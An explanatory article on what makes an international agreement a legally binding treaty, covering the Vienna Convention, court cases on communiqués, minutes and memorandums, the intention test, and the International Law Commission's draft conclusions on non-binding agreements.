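# What makes an international agreement a treaty: accession, withdrawal and implementation provisions

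## What is a treaty, and what else can states agree to?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Treaties can set arms-control limits or trade rules, and the Charter of the United Nations is also a treaty. States also sign many texts that look like treaties, sometimes with presidents signing at summits, without intending to take on any legal obligation. These texts are usually called political commitments, though the UN's lawyers call them "non-legally binding international agreements".

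The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, defines the term "treaty" and sets out the main rules on making, applying and ending treaties. Governments negotiated it from a draft by the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law.

### The definition

Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The agreement may consist of one document or several related ones, and it may have any name.

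An agreement needs at least two sides, so a government that announces a policy on its own has not concluded a treaty. Under the definition, the sides must also be states, which excludes contracts between governments and companies. The definition also excludes agreements with international organisations, but only because the Commission feared that covering them would complicate and delay its draft. The Commission explained in its commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Documents of the Conference*, that it had not changed its view of their legal nature. Article 3 of the Convention preserves their legal force, and lawyers call them treaties too.

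States can also bind themselves orally, for example through an agreement between their foreign ministers. *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), cites the standard US restatement of the law as authority that oral agreements are equally binding under customary law, though their terms may be hard to prove. The Commission limited its draft to written agreements for clarity and simplicity.

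The words about documents and names are there because treaties vary in form and title. Many treaties consist of two letters, one proposing terms and the other accepting them. The Commission listed "declaration", "charter", "covenant", "pact", "act" and a dozen or so other titles, and found no systematic link between any title and any type of transaction. It was sure that an "agreed minute" or a "memorandum of understanding" could be a treaty, but many memorandums of understanding today are not. *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2024) records that Singapore's delegation spoke in 2022 of the "prevalent use" of non-binding ones.

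Domestic law may define "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents conclude many agreements without that vote that are still treaties under international law. Article 2(2) of the Vienna Convention leaves such national usages unaffected. A politician who says an agreement "isn't a treaty" may therefore mean only that it didn't go to the Senate for a vote.

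Most of the hard cases depend on the remaining phrase, "governed by international law". The Commission used it to exclude agreements between two states that a national legal system regulates, such as one government's lease of an office building from another under local property law. Its members also discussed adding a further element, the intention to create obligations under international law. Some thought this would be harmful because it might imply that states could always choose between international and domestic law, when often they could not. Others held that an agreement between states falls under international law by its nature, at least in the first instance. The Commission left intention out of the text because it considered that the phrase already covered it so far as it was relevant.

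This was a slightly awkward compromise. The definition only implies what separates a treaty from a political commitment, and it contains no test for detecting the difference, so courts have had to develop one.

The definition also does not require final clauses, the closing provisions on matters such as signature, ratification, accession, entry into force, withdrawal and languages. It does not require an implementation provision either, which is a clause obliging states to pass laws or set up authorities at home. Other articles of the Vienna Convention make sense only if a treaty can lack such clauses. Article 24 has a fallback rule for treaties with no provision on entry into force. Article 15 allows a state to join by accession even where the treaty does not provide for it, if the negotiating states or all the parties agree. Article 56 covers only treaties with no provision on withdrawal.

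### The Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment

The best-known political commitment is the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), or Helsinki Final Act. States from both sides of the Cold War signed it after two years of negotiation; the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library counts 35. Leonid Brezhnev signed for the Soviet Union. The signatories pledged, among other things, to treat one another's frontiers as inviolable and to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

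The Helsinki Final Act resembles a treaty. It is in writing, states agreed on it, and "act" is on the Commission's list of treaty titles. It also has some of a treaty's usual closing provisions: there are six language versions, and Finland's government keeps the original and sends out true copies. In the tenth principle, the participants promise to "implement" the Act's provisions.

But that same principle distinguishes the participating states' legal obligations from the provisions of the Final Act. The states will conform with their legal obligations under international law, and they will "furthermore" pay due regard to the provisions of the Final Act. There would be little reason to add the second commitment if the Final Act itself created legal obligations. The closing part of the Final Act is more explicit. It includes a request that Finland send the text to the UN Secretary-General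 with a statement that the Final Act "is not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the Charter", which requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN.

The negotiators deliberately made the Final Act non-binding. In the *Memorandum From Denis Clift of the National Security Council Staff*, written for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Clift described the devices that marked it as such. One was the bar on registration, from which Clift inferred that an unregistered text is neither a treaty nor an international agreement. Another was a planned letter in which Finland would tell the Secretary-General explicitly that the Final Act was neither. The letter is much stronger evidence, since states sometimes fail to register real treaties. Before leaving for Helsinki, President Ford said publicly that the document was "neither a treaty nor is it legally binding on any participating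 State" and that it contained "political and moral commitments".

A political commitment can restate a legal duty that comes from another source. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, for example, the participating states promised to refrain from the threat or use of force, which the UN Charter had already required of its members for thirty years. A UN member that invaded its neighbour in 1976 would have broken the law by violating the Charter, not the Final Act.

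Forteau, whom the Commission appointed to lead its current work on non-binding agreements, points out that a political commitment can still have legal effects and that international law can still apply to it in some respects. Governments like these agreements because they are quick and flexible. Forteau (2025), *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, reports that the vast majority of the delegations that commented stressed the topic's practical importance, given how many such texts there now are. The delegations don't agree on what to call them. Austria wants to keep "agreement" for binding texts and call the rest "arrangements", and the United Kingdom has also asked for a different word.

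### The life of a treaty

Most multilateral treaties (those among many states) pass through the same stages, and the Vienna Convention is a convenient example.

States first negotiate the text of a treaty. Their delegates usually need a document called "full powers" to show that they can act for their state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one, and the states concerned can dispense with the requirement. Delegates accredited to a conference can also adopt a text without full powers. States negotiated the Vienna Convention in two sessions in Vienna, in the springs of 1968 and 1969.

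The delegates then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. At an international conference this takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's obligations. The International Law Commission emphasized in its commentary to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that a vote for the text is in no sense consent to be bound, which takes a further act. The conference adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969.

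Signature opened the next day. A signature can bind a state at once if the negotiators meant it to, which lawyers call a definitive signature. In large treaties, the state usually still has to ratify after signing. Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

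Ratification is the state's formal confirmation that it accepts the treaty as binding. People often use the word for a vote in parliament, but the Commission distinguished that vote, which is a domestic requirement, from the international act of exchanging or depositing a document. The office that receives deposited documents is the depositary. Accession has the same effect as ratification for a state that did not sign. Nigeria was the first to ratify the Vienna Convention, in July 1969, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

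A treaty binds the states that have consented to it once it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the condition for entry into force, and if it does not, every negotiating state must consent first. The Vienna Convention required thirty days to pass after the thirty-fifth ratification or accession. Togo provided the thirty-fifth on 28 December 1979, and the Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption. Under the Convention, a state that has consented to a treaty is a "contracting State", and it becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it.

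A party should then implement the treaty by passing any laws and creating any authorities it needs to carry out its obligations. Under Article 27, it cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform them.

Withdrawal, which some treaties call denunciation, is a party's lawful exit from a treaty. Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw only as the treaty or the Convention allows. The Treaty Database's column for renunciations of the Convention is empty, so no party seems to have left it.

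### *Pacta sunt servanda*

This procedure matters because of the rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Article 26 of the Vienna Convention provides that every treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it" and that they must perform it in good faith.

The rule applies only to treaties, so it does not cover the Helsinki Final Act. The treaty must also be in force, so no state was obliged to perform the Vienna Convention as such between its adoption in 1969 and its entry into force in 1980. The duty binds only the parties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party state without that state's consent.

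### Who is bound by the Vienna Convention?

China acceded to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 3 September 1997, and the Convention entered into force for it a month later. The Treaty Database lists 119 parties, the newest being Seychelles, which acceded in May 2026. France and India are not on the list.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 24 April 1970 but is not a party to it. President Nixon urged the Senate to consent to ratification in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has never consented. The State Department nonetheless considers many of the Convention's provisions to be customary international law, according to a statement reproduced in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow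 them and accept them as law. Article 38 of the Convention expressly allows for a treaty's rules to bind non-parties as customary law.

In practice, then, American lawyers argue about treaties in much the same terms as everyone else. But the United States accepts many, not necessarily all, of the Convention's rules as custom, and custom would in principle govern a dispute between the United States and China over whether a text was a treaty, because China is a party to the Convention and the United States is not. *Pacta sunt servanda* would not be in doubt, because the Convention's preamble treats it as universally recognised.

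The American position also shows why it helps to separate whether a text is a treaty from whether a given state is bound by it. The first depends on what the states that made the text agreed to create, and the second on what the given state did afterwards. The Vienna Convention is a treaty, but the United States is not bound by it as a treaty because it never ratified it. President Ford signed the Helsinki Final Act, but the United States is not bound by that either, because the Act is not a treaty. News reports often confuse the two questions, treating a country's refusal to ratify as proof that an agreement "isn't binding", or a signing ceremony as proof that it is.

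Both questions now arise for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments have endorsed several texts on AI, and researchers have drafted much stricter agreements for them to sign, which include some of a treaty's usual closing clauses but not others. A party that trains a system it promised not to train breaks international law if such a text is a treaty, but not if it is a political commitment.

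## How do courts decide whether a text is legally binding?

Courts usually face this question when one government relies on an old document and another denies that it ever had legal force. In four of the seven cases that have shaped the answer, a government used the document to bring its neighbour before a court or to stop a court from hearing the dispute. In the other three, a government claimed that the document had fixed a boundary.

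Five of the seven cases went to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, so its power to hear a case can depend on a text in which they agreed to go there.

### An unsigned communiqué and some signed minutes

Greece and Turkey disagreed about the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and issued a joint communiqué directly to the press. Neither signed or initialled it. According to the communiqué, they had "decided" that the two countries should resolve their problems peacefully, by negotiation and, for the continental shelf, through the ICJ. In August 1976 Greece took the dispute to the Court on its own and cited the communiqué as one of two grounds for jurisdiction.

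Greece emphasised the French words for "decided" and "must be resolved", which it considered the language of obligation. The most modest of its fallback arguments was that Turkey at least had to negotiate an agreement to go to court. Turkey replied in written observations that a joint communiqué "does not amount to an agreement under international law". It argued that even if the communiqué were an agreement, Turkey would have had to ratify it, and that the prime ministers had never agreed on exactly what to submit to the court.

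The ICJ (1978) knew of no rule that prevented a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, so it refused to decide the matter on form. The answer depended on the nature of the transaction behind the communiqué, and to determine this the Court had to look "above all to its actual terms and to the particular circumstances" in which the governments drew it up. Later courts have repeatedly quoted this passage.

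The circumstances weakened Greece's case. When Greece first proposed going to the Court, in January 1975, Turkey agreed in principle, but only if they went jointly and after talks on the terms. Greece accepted this and agreed that the talks should produce a special agreement, a treaty in which two states jointly submit a defined dispute to a court. Greece brought a draft to a meeting in Rome less than two weeks before the Brussels meeting, but the Turkish delegation was not ready to discuss it. The ICJ thought it unlikely that Turkey's prime minister would then have given up his country's conditions in such broad and imprecise language, especially as the same communiqué brought forward a meeting of experts on the shelf. Greece's later conduct also counted against it. Its diplomatic notes still called a special agreement "necessary", and before it sued, it had never mentioned going to the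 Court alone on the basis of the communiqué.

The Court found, by twelve votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. On the communiqué, it held only that the prime ministers had not made an immediate commitment to let either side sue unilaterally, and it declined to rule on any other implications. The case therefore does not show that the communiqué had no legal force. *Separate Opinion of Judge Tarazi* argues that the communiqué's form was no reason to deny it all legal value. It cites Islamic law and the French Civil Code for the principle that the parties' intention matters more than the literal meaning of their words.

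Sixteen years later the Court reached the opposite result on a text that looked hardly more formal. Qatar and Bahrain disputed the Hawar islands and other matters, and the King of Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In 1987 they agreed in an exchange of letters to refer all the disputed matters to the ICJ, but they could not agree on how to define them. At a summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a short document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed the earlier agreements and gave the king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the parties could submit the matter to the Court under a formula that Bahrain had proposed and Qatar now accepted. Qatar sued in July 1991.

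Both sides agreed that the 1987 letters were binding. Bahrain maintained that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. It produced a statement from its foreign minister, who said he had never considered himself to be committing Bahrain to a legally binding agreement. He explained that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty concerning the state's territory could take effect only after it was enacted as law, so he could not have signed one with immediate effect. Bahrain also argued that Qatar had not treated the minutes as a treaty. Qatar had waited six months to register them with the UN, had not filed them with the Arab League and had not followed its own constitutional procedures.

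In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the ICJ held by fifteen votes to one that the minutes at issue created rights and obligations in international law. They listed commitments that the two governments had accepted, whereas ordinary minutes only give an account of discussions and summarise points of agreement and disagreement. The Court did not find it necessary to consider what either foreign minister might have intended. Bahrain's minister had signed a text recording commitments, some of them for immediate application, and could not say afterwards that he had meant to sign only a "statement recording a political understanding". The Court also gave no weight to the minutes' late registration or to Qatar's possible disregard of its own constitution.

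This is hard on a minister who honestly believed he was signing only a political commitment, but the alternative would be worse, because any government could then escape an inconvenient agreement by producing a statement from whoever signed it.

After finding that the minutes were binding, the ICJ still had to decide whether Qatar could sue alone. An earlier draft had allowed "either of the two parties" to go to the Court, and Bahrain had insisted on changing this to "the two parties". The ICJ gave the two states until the end of November 1994 to submit the whole dispute. It did not find that it had jurisdiction until February 1995, and the vote was much closer, at ten to five (United Nations, 1995).

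### Two boundary texts

On 1 June 1975, President Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon and General Yakubu Gowon, Nigeria's head of state, signed the Maroua Declaration in Cameroon, which extended the two countries' maritime boundary along a line they had marked on a British Admiralty chart. Officers overthrew Gowon eight weeks later, and later Nigerian governments refused to accept the line.

In *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, Cameroon relied on the declaration as a binding boundary agreement. Nigeria answered that its constitution at the time had required the approval of the Supreme Military Council, which had never given it, and that Cameroon should have known this. The ICJ ruled for Cameroon in 2002. It treated the declaration's status as a treaty as almost too obvious to discuss, because the declaration was a written agreement between states that traced a boundary and was therefore governed by international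 law. Forteau notes that the judges did not mention the *Aegean Sea* case on this point or set out any general method.

The court spent more time on Nigeria's constitution. A head of state's office carries the power to represent the state, and other governments may rely on that power unless the state has at least properly publicised a limit on it. States have no general duty to keep track of constitutional developments in neighbouring states. It also mattered that the two leaders had exchanged letters in the summer of 1975 to correct an error in one of the coordinates, which suggests that they regarded the line as binding.

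The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, considered a similar text in *Bangladesh/Myanmar* (2012). In November 1974, the heads of the Bangladeshi and Burmese delegations had signed "Agreed Minutes" describing a boundary in the territorial sea, the belt of water nearest the coast. Bangladesh argued that the minutes were a binding agreement, that the two sides had confirmed them in 2008 and that both had acted on them for decades. Myanmar called them an understanding between negotiators, conditional on a full maritime boundary treaty that was never concluded.

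The Tribunal agreed with Myanmar that the 1974 minutes were not binding. It accepted, in a passage that Forteau quotes, that a document's status depends on its "legal nature and content" rather than its name. But the minutes presented the boundary as one part of a comprehensive treaty still under negotiation, and Burma had refused to sign the treaty that Bangladesh had drafted. The head of the Burmese delegation was a naval officer whose office gave him no power to bind his country, and nobody had shown that he carried full powers. Neither state had put the minutes through its constitutional procedure for treaties, which the Tribunal took as a further sign that they had not meant them to be binding.

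That last argument is hard to reconcile with *Qatar v. Bahrain*, in which the ICJ had refused to draw the same inference from Qatar's failure to follow its own constitution. The different signatories explain part of the contrast. A foreign minister can bind a state by signing, so his signature in Doha was itself considerable evidence that the text was binding, whereas more depended on the other evidence when the signatory was a naval officer.

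### An award on the South China Sea

In 2002, China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea*. They undertook to resolve their disputes in the sea by peaceful means, through consultations and negotiations between the states directly concerned. The Philippines began an arbitration against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part but published a position paper arguing that the declaration obliged both countries to negotiate and therefore ruled out arbitration. If the declaration had been a binding agreement to that effect, the tribunal might have had to end the case. The Philippines said that the declaration was a political document.

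In its 2015 award on jurisdiction, the tribunal acknowledged that the declaration had some features of a treaty. It was a formal text with a preamble, government representatives had signed it, and it called the signatories "Parties". But the tribunal required "a clear intention to establish rights and obligations", in words quoted by Forteau, and did not find one. Much of the declaration only reaffirmed the states' existing duties, and other parts described cooperation that they might explore. The negotiating history was even more damaging to China's argument that the declaration was binding. The ASEAN states had wanted a binding code of conduct and had settled for the declaration as a step towards one, and Chinese officials had described the planned text as a political document, not a legal one.

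China also relied on several joint statements with the Philippines, some of which used the word "agree". The tribunal noted that the word appeared among other terms that were "political and aspirational". Forteau observes that even the word "agree" is therefore not decisive.

### Somalia, Kenya and the entry-into-force clause

On 7 April 2009, Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's minister for national planning and international cooperation signed a memorandum of understanding in Nairobi. The two countries had overlapping claims to seabed in the Indian Ocean. Under the memorandum, neither would object when the other sent its claim to the UN commission that reviews the outer limits of continental shelves. It also included a paragraph under which they would agree on their boundary after the commission made its recommendations.

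In 2014 Somalia asked the ICJ to draw the boundary. Kenya had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, except for disputes that the parties had agreed to settle by another method. Kenya argued that the memorandum was such an agreement. This argument depended on the memorandum being a treaty, but Somalia questioned whether it had ever become binding.

The Court held in 2017 that the memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, and gave brief reasons. The memorandum was a written document recording the two states' agreement on points governed by international law. It provided that it "shall enter into force upon its signature", which the Court considered "indicative of the instrument's binding character". Kenya had also registered it with the UN, and Somalia had not protested against the registration for almost five years. Forteau sees this as a considerable departure from the Court's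 approach in the 1978 *Aegean Sea* case, because the Court relied mainly on the text's content and the type of clauses in it, again without mentioning that case.

The Court did not say why an entry-into-force clause is evidence that a text is binding, but governments that intended to create no obligations would have little reason to specify when the text took effect. The clause was only one of three pieces of evidence, and the Court did not call it conclusive. A text can also be binding without such a clause, as the Court found with the Doha minutes.

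The clause also established how the two states had consented. Somalia argued that its transitional constitution required parliament to ratify the memorandum. The transitional parliament had voted to reject it in August 2009, less than four months after the signing. On this view, Somalia had never consented, even though its minister had signed.

The Court found that the memorandum took effect on signature and did not mention ratification, so international law required no further step. The Somali minister was not a foreign minister, but he had full powers from his prime minister. As for the breach of Somalia's own law, Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, which the Court applied as customary law, lets a state escape a treaty on this ground only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The Court saw no reason to think Kenya knew the minister's signature might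 not be enough. It repeated its remark from the Nigerian case that governments need not keep track of one another's constitutions. Somalia had also been slow to raise its doubts.

A parliament's refusal can therefore come too late to stop an agreement from binding the state. If a government wants its legislature to have the final say, the safest way is to write a ratification requirement into the agreement, where the other side can see it. The court accepted Kenya's argument that the memorandum was binding but still rejected its objection to jurisdiction. The judges read the paragraph on the boundary as an expectation that the two states would negotiate. It did not commit them to any particular method of settlement, so the judges let Somalia's case go ahead.

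### A convention that was not a treaty

The most recent case concerned three islands off the coast of Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. The largest covers 0.07 square kilometres at high tide, and none has ever had permanent inhabitants. In 2003, after decades of negotiation, Gabon produced a photocopy of a "Convention". Gabon said that the two countries' presidents had signed it in the city of Bata on 12 September 1974, and that this "Bata Convention" had settled who owned the islands and where the land and sea boundaries ran.

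Nobody could find the original convention. Gabon blamed the climate and a shortage of trained archivists. Gabon's best evidence was an October 1974 letter from its president to the French ambassador, with copies of the text attached, held in the French foreign ministry's archives. Equatorial Guinea's lawyer, Philippe Sands, told the judges that Gabon was relying on "a photocopy of a photocopy", DW reported. Equatorial Guinea also pointed to discrepancies between the surviving versions and said that Gabon had never mentioned the convention in nearly thirty years of talks. In a 2004 letter to the UN, it had argued that the text was at most a preliminary document subject to further negotiation.

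A treaty can exist even if the parties have no text that both accept as authentic, so the ICJ (2025) did not decide the case on the ground that the original was missing. The judges thought there was some reason to believe that the presidents had signed something in Bata, and they assumed for the sake of argument that the copies were faithful. They then had to decide whether the signed text was a treaty.

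The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found, by fourteen votes to one, that the Bata Convention was not a treaty having the force of law. The Court acknowledged that the document "could be characterized as a treaty", as quoted in *A Commentary on the Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands*, an article on EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog. It had the right title for a treaty, and the Court had assumed that two heads of state had signed it. But *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a note on the judgment by the law firm Fietta, reports the Court's statement that the "intention of the parties to be legally bound is necessary".

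The two governments' conduct after 1974 is the strongest evidence for this result. If Gabon had thought it held a binding treaty giving it the islands, it would have had every reason to say so during three decades of negotiations over them.

### The intention test

In these cases, the courts asked whether the states intended to create rights and obligations under international law. They looked for this intention in the terms of the text and the circumstances in which the states made it. The form of the document predicted very little. Only one of the two sets of minutes was binding, and only one of the two declarations. A memorandum of understanding was a treaty, but a text called a convention was not.

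The ICJ gave its fullest statement of the test in *Bolivia v. Chile* (2018). Landlocked Bolivia claimed that Chile had bound itself to negotiate over giving it access to the Pacific, citing the 1975 Charaña declaration among other documents. The Court said that the terms, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations must demonstrate an intention to be legally bound. If the text does not express that intention, a court may establish it "on the basis of an objective examination of all the evidence" (quoted in Forteau). The Charaña declaration failed this test even though both countries' presidents had signed it.

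Forteau also finds from the case law that courts decide case by case, without any presumption for or against a treaty. They do not rely on the Vienna Convention's rules of treaty interpretation, since those rules apply only if the text is a treaty, which is what the court is trying to find out. He has proposed that the International Law Commission adopt the intention test in its conclusions on non-binding agreements.

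### What counts as intention?

Lawyers who accept this test disagree about what counts as intention. On an objective reading, it is what the text shows to an outsider, while on a subjective reading it is what the signatories actually meant. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the Organization of American States on legal matters, treats these as separate methods but accepts that they often lead to the same conclusion.

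Jan Klabbers, a professor of international law in Helsinki, is at the objective end of the debate. He argues that any commitment on which states mutually agree is in principle a treaty, even if it appears in a memorandum of understanding. On his view, real commitments in a text are legally binding even if a signatory intended otherwise. Some members of the International Law Commission similarly thought that an agreement between states falls under international law by its nature. Klabbers's strongest support comes from *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where the Court found commitments in the minutes, concluded directly that they created legal obligations, and set the ministers' intentions aside. In its judgments on the Maroua Declaration and the Somali memorandum, the Court also moved quickly from the content of the text to its legal force.

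Anthony Aust, a former legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, gave more weight to what governments want. His 1986 article *The Theory and Practice of Informal International Instruments* describes how states regularly choose non-binding texts, not least because they are easier to keep confidential. If states can make that choice, a court has to find out whether they did, using the wording as evidence. Aust did not think that a minister's private thoughts could override a clear text, so "subjective" is a slightly unfair label for him. The rulings on the Bangladeshi minutes, the South China Sea declaration, the Charaña declaration and the Bata Convention fit his view much better than Klabbers's. All four texts contained language that a reader could take for commitments, but the judges still examined whether the states had meant to be bound.

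Both sides can find support in the *Aegean Sea* judgment. The Court's test mentions only terms and circumstances, but the Court concluded that the communiqué "was not intended to" create the commitment that Greece claimed.

One way to reconcile *Qatar v. Bahrain* with the other cases is to read it narrowly. Masahiko Asada, whom Forteau cites with apparent approval, suggests that the Court meant to exclude only statements of intention made after the event. This fits what the Court said about the Bahraini foreign minister's 1992 statement, but fits less well with its discussion of whether Qatar had intended to conclude an agreement when it signed the minutes in December 1990. The Court found no proof that Qatar had lacked this intention, but added that a lack of intention could not "prevail over the actual terms" of the minutes in any case. This goes further than Asada's reading allows, and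 it is hard to see how the Court could have found the Bata Convention not binding if it had applied the same reasoning there.

Most authorities now favour Aust's view. According to Forteau, Klabbers appears to be alone in his, and both state practice and case law contradict it. The EU's Court of Justice also considered the question in 2004, in a dispute over guidelines that the European Commission had agreed with the United States. France argued that the guidelines' content should decide whether they were an international agreement, but the court agreed with the Commission that the parties' intention should decide.

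The objective reading still influences which evidence courts accept. They look for intention in texts, diplomatic notes and conduct, and they distrust a signatory's later account of what he intended. The two readings lead to different results mainly when a text reads like a set of commitments but its signatories did not treat it as one. Governments can avoid that problem by stating in the text whether it is binding, and Forteau finds broad agreement among states that a clearly expressed intention prevails.

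## Do a text's wording and closing clauses settle the matter?

An explicit statement that a text is not legally binding usually settles the matter. Many texts have no such statement, so lawyers have to infer the states' intention from indicators such as the title, the verbs and the closing clauses. Most indicators are weak evidence alone, because governments put treaty-like clauses in political commitments and sometimes conclude treaties with hardly any closing clauses.

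### Express disclaimers

In 2022 the United Kingdom and Rwanda signed a memorandum of understanding on sending asylum seekers from the UK to Rwanda. The governments included a sentence saying it was not binding in international law, so it was clearly a political commitment, even without an analysis of its verbs. The UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, and within weeks the two governments signed a treaty on the same subject. The distinction between treaties and political commitments still became an issue in a later arbitration between the two countries under their Asylum Partnership Agreement, according to Santalova in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The arbitrators gave their award in 2026, while the International Law Commission was debating how much weight a disclaimer should carry.

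Forteau had proposed to the Commission that if all the parties expressly indicated whether their agreement was binding, this would be sufficient to identify their intention. States commented on the proposal in autumn 2025, before the Commission had debated it. After hearing from states and the Commission's members, Forteau offered a revised version that gave weight to an express indication without making it decisive. The Drafting Committee, the group of members that works out the wording, then narrowed the rule to disclaimers. Under its version, a statement in the agreement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient to identify the intention" of the participants.

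Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, his statement as the committee's chair, explained that the word "normally" was there because other provisions might contradict the disclaimer. For example, two governments might reuse an old treaty's ICJ dispute clause in a memorandum that also disclaims legal force, and a court would then have to decide which clause they had meant. Some members also feared that a stricter rule would let governments write binding terms and disown them in one sentence. Santalova adds that people without legal training often draft these texts, which makes contradictions more likely.

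Some members wanted to go further and presume that a text with a disclaimer is not binding. Others objected to presumptions in general, or thought this one would conflict with the principle of weighing all the evidence together. The committee decided that the commentary should explain why the rule contains no presumption. The difference looks small in practice, because under either approach a government trying to enforce such a text will probably lose unless something in the text clearly contradicts the disclaimer.

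Opponents of a presumption also pointed out that a text is not binding just because it lacks a disclaimer. The Helsinki Final Act, for example, bars its registration with the UN but has no sentence denying that it is legally binding.

A disclaimer can also have exceptions. Louis Savadogo, who leads the Commission's work on piracy, drew its attention to two codes of conduct for maritime security in African and neighbouring waters. Both expressly disclaim legal force except for one provision, which concerns mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and consultations in the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct. Forteau had written in his third report that a single binding provision automatically turns an agreement into a treaty. After Savadogo raised these examples, Forteau promised to address such cases in the commentary.

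Forteau's original view follows from the definition of a treaty, which does not require every provision to create an obligation. But calling the whole Yaoundé Code a treaty would be misleading if readers took it to mean that a state could sue over the non-binding provisions. It seems more accurate to describe the code as a long political commitment that contains a very short treaty.

### The Commission's draft conclusions

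The rule on disclaimers is the last of five draft conclusions that the Drafting Committee adopted in May 2026. The first two concern the project's purpose and its relationship to governments' own procedures. Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, international organisations or both that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding legal effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For example, a political commitment may help a court interpret a treaty.

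Draft conclusion 4 adopts the courts' intention test. The participants may say in the agreement whether they intend to be bound. If they do not say, a reader can establish their intention from indicators "assessed as a whole", and Fife stressed that no single indicator is sufficient. Like the courts, the reader has to judge each agreement separately, whatever its label.

Forteau's proposal provided that an agreement is not binding "in the absence of any intention" to be legally bound. The committee changed "any" to "an" to show that it meant a single intention common to the participants. Fife acknowledged that it might not always be possible to establish a common intention. In that case the text is presumably not a treaty, so the government that relies on it bears the risk of the uncertainty. This comes close to a presumption against treaties, although the committee did not call it one.

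Many members relied on the ICJ's 2025 judgment on the Bata Convention for these conclusions, but Santalova reports that three members, including Fife, urged caution. They thought the main question in that case was whether the text was a treaty or only a draft of one. A draft treaty is different from a finished political commitment, and evidence that two presidents had not finished negotiating does not show that they had chosen a non-binding form.

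There is still no list of indicators. Forteau's second report examined the indicators at length but proposed no conclusions on them. His third report, of February 2026, covered states' comments and the Bata judgment, and began to examine the legal implications of non-binding agreements. He is due to propose conclusions on the indicators in 2027, and Santalova expects an illustrative list that leaves room for other evidence.

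According to Santalova, the full International Law Commission provisionally adopted the five draft conclusions at its 2026 session. It was due to consider the commentaries in July, and it adopted its annual report as a whole on 30 July. States then respond to the report in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* gives 26 October 2026 as the recommended start date for the debate. States had commented on Forteau's original proposals a year earlier, and those comments shaped the current text.

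### "Shall", "will" and other wording

Until the Commission produces its list, the best-known guide to wording is one by Anthony Aust, the former British legal adviser. His textbook *Modern Treaty Law and Practice* (2000) has an appendix that pairs the usual terms of a treaty with terms he considered suitable for a memorandum of understanding, by which he meant a non-binding text. These are some of the pairs:

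| Treaty | Non-binding memorandum |
| --- | --- |
| agreement | arrangement, understanding |
| article | paragraph |
| parties | participants |
| agree | decide, accept, approve |
| shall | will |
| undertake | carry out |
| rights | benefits |
| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into effect, come into operation |
| equally authentic (of language versions) | equally valid |

The convention is very useful as drafting advice. If two foreign ministries know it and follow it throughout, their text shows clearly what they intended. The Helsinki Final Act mostly fits the right-hand column, with its "participating States" that "will" respect one another's sovereignty. The Commission's Drafting Committee follows a similar convention. It chose "participants" over "parties" for its draft conclusions, and referred to the "adoption" of non-binding agreements because the Vienna Convention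 uses "conclusion" for treaties.

Aust's list is less reliable evidence about a text whose drafters may never have seen it. China and the ASEAN states called themselves "Parties" in their 2002 declaration on the South China Sea, but the tribunal still found the declaration non-binding. Greece based much of its case in the *Aegean Sea* dispute on the word "decided", which the list puts on the non-binding side. Greece was working from a French text, and the list is also less reliable for French texts because French has no exact equivalent of the contrast between "shall" and "will".

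Governments that share a language can also disagree about whether a text is binding. Aust described how American officials treated some defence memorandums as binding, while their British counterparts regarded the same kind of text as a political commitment. Fife said that a common intention may be hard to find partly because states attach different meanings to the same term.

The Inter-American Juridical Committee's *Guidelines for Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (2020) treat a text's language and certain final clauses as evidence of its status, along with the circumstances in which the states made it and their later practice. The guidelines also encourage governments to specify in advance what kind of agreement they are making and to check that the other side has the same understanding. This is better advice than any list of binding and non-binding verbs, because a government can use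 "will" consistently and its partner may still read it as "shall".

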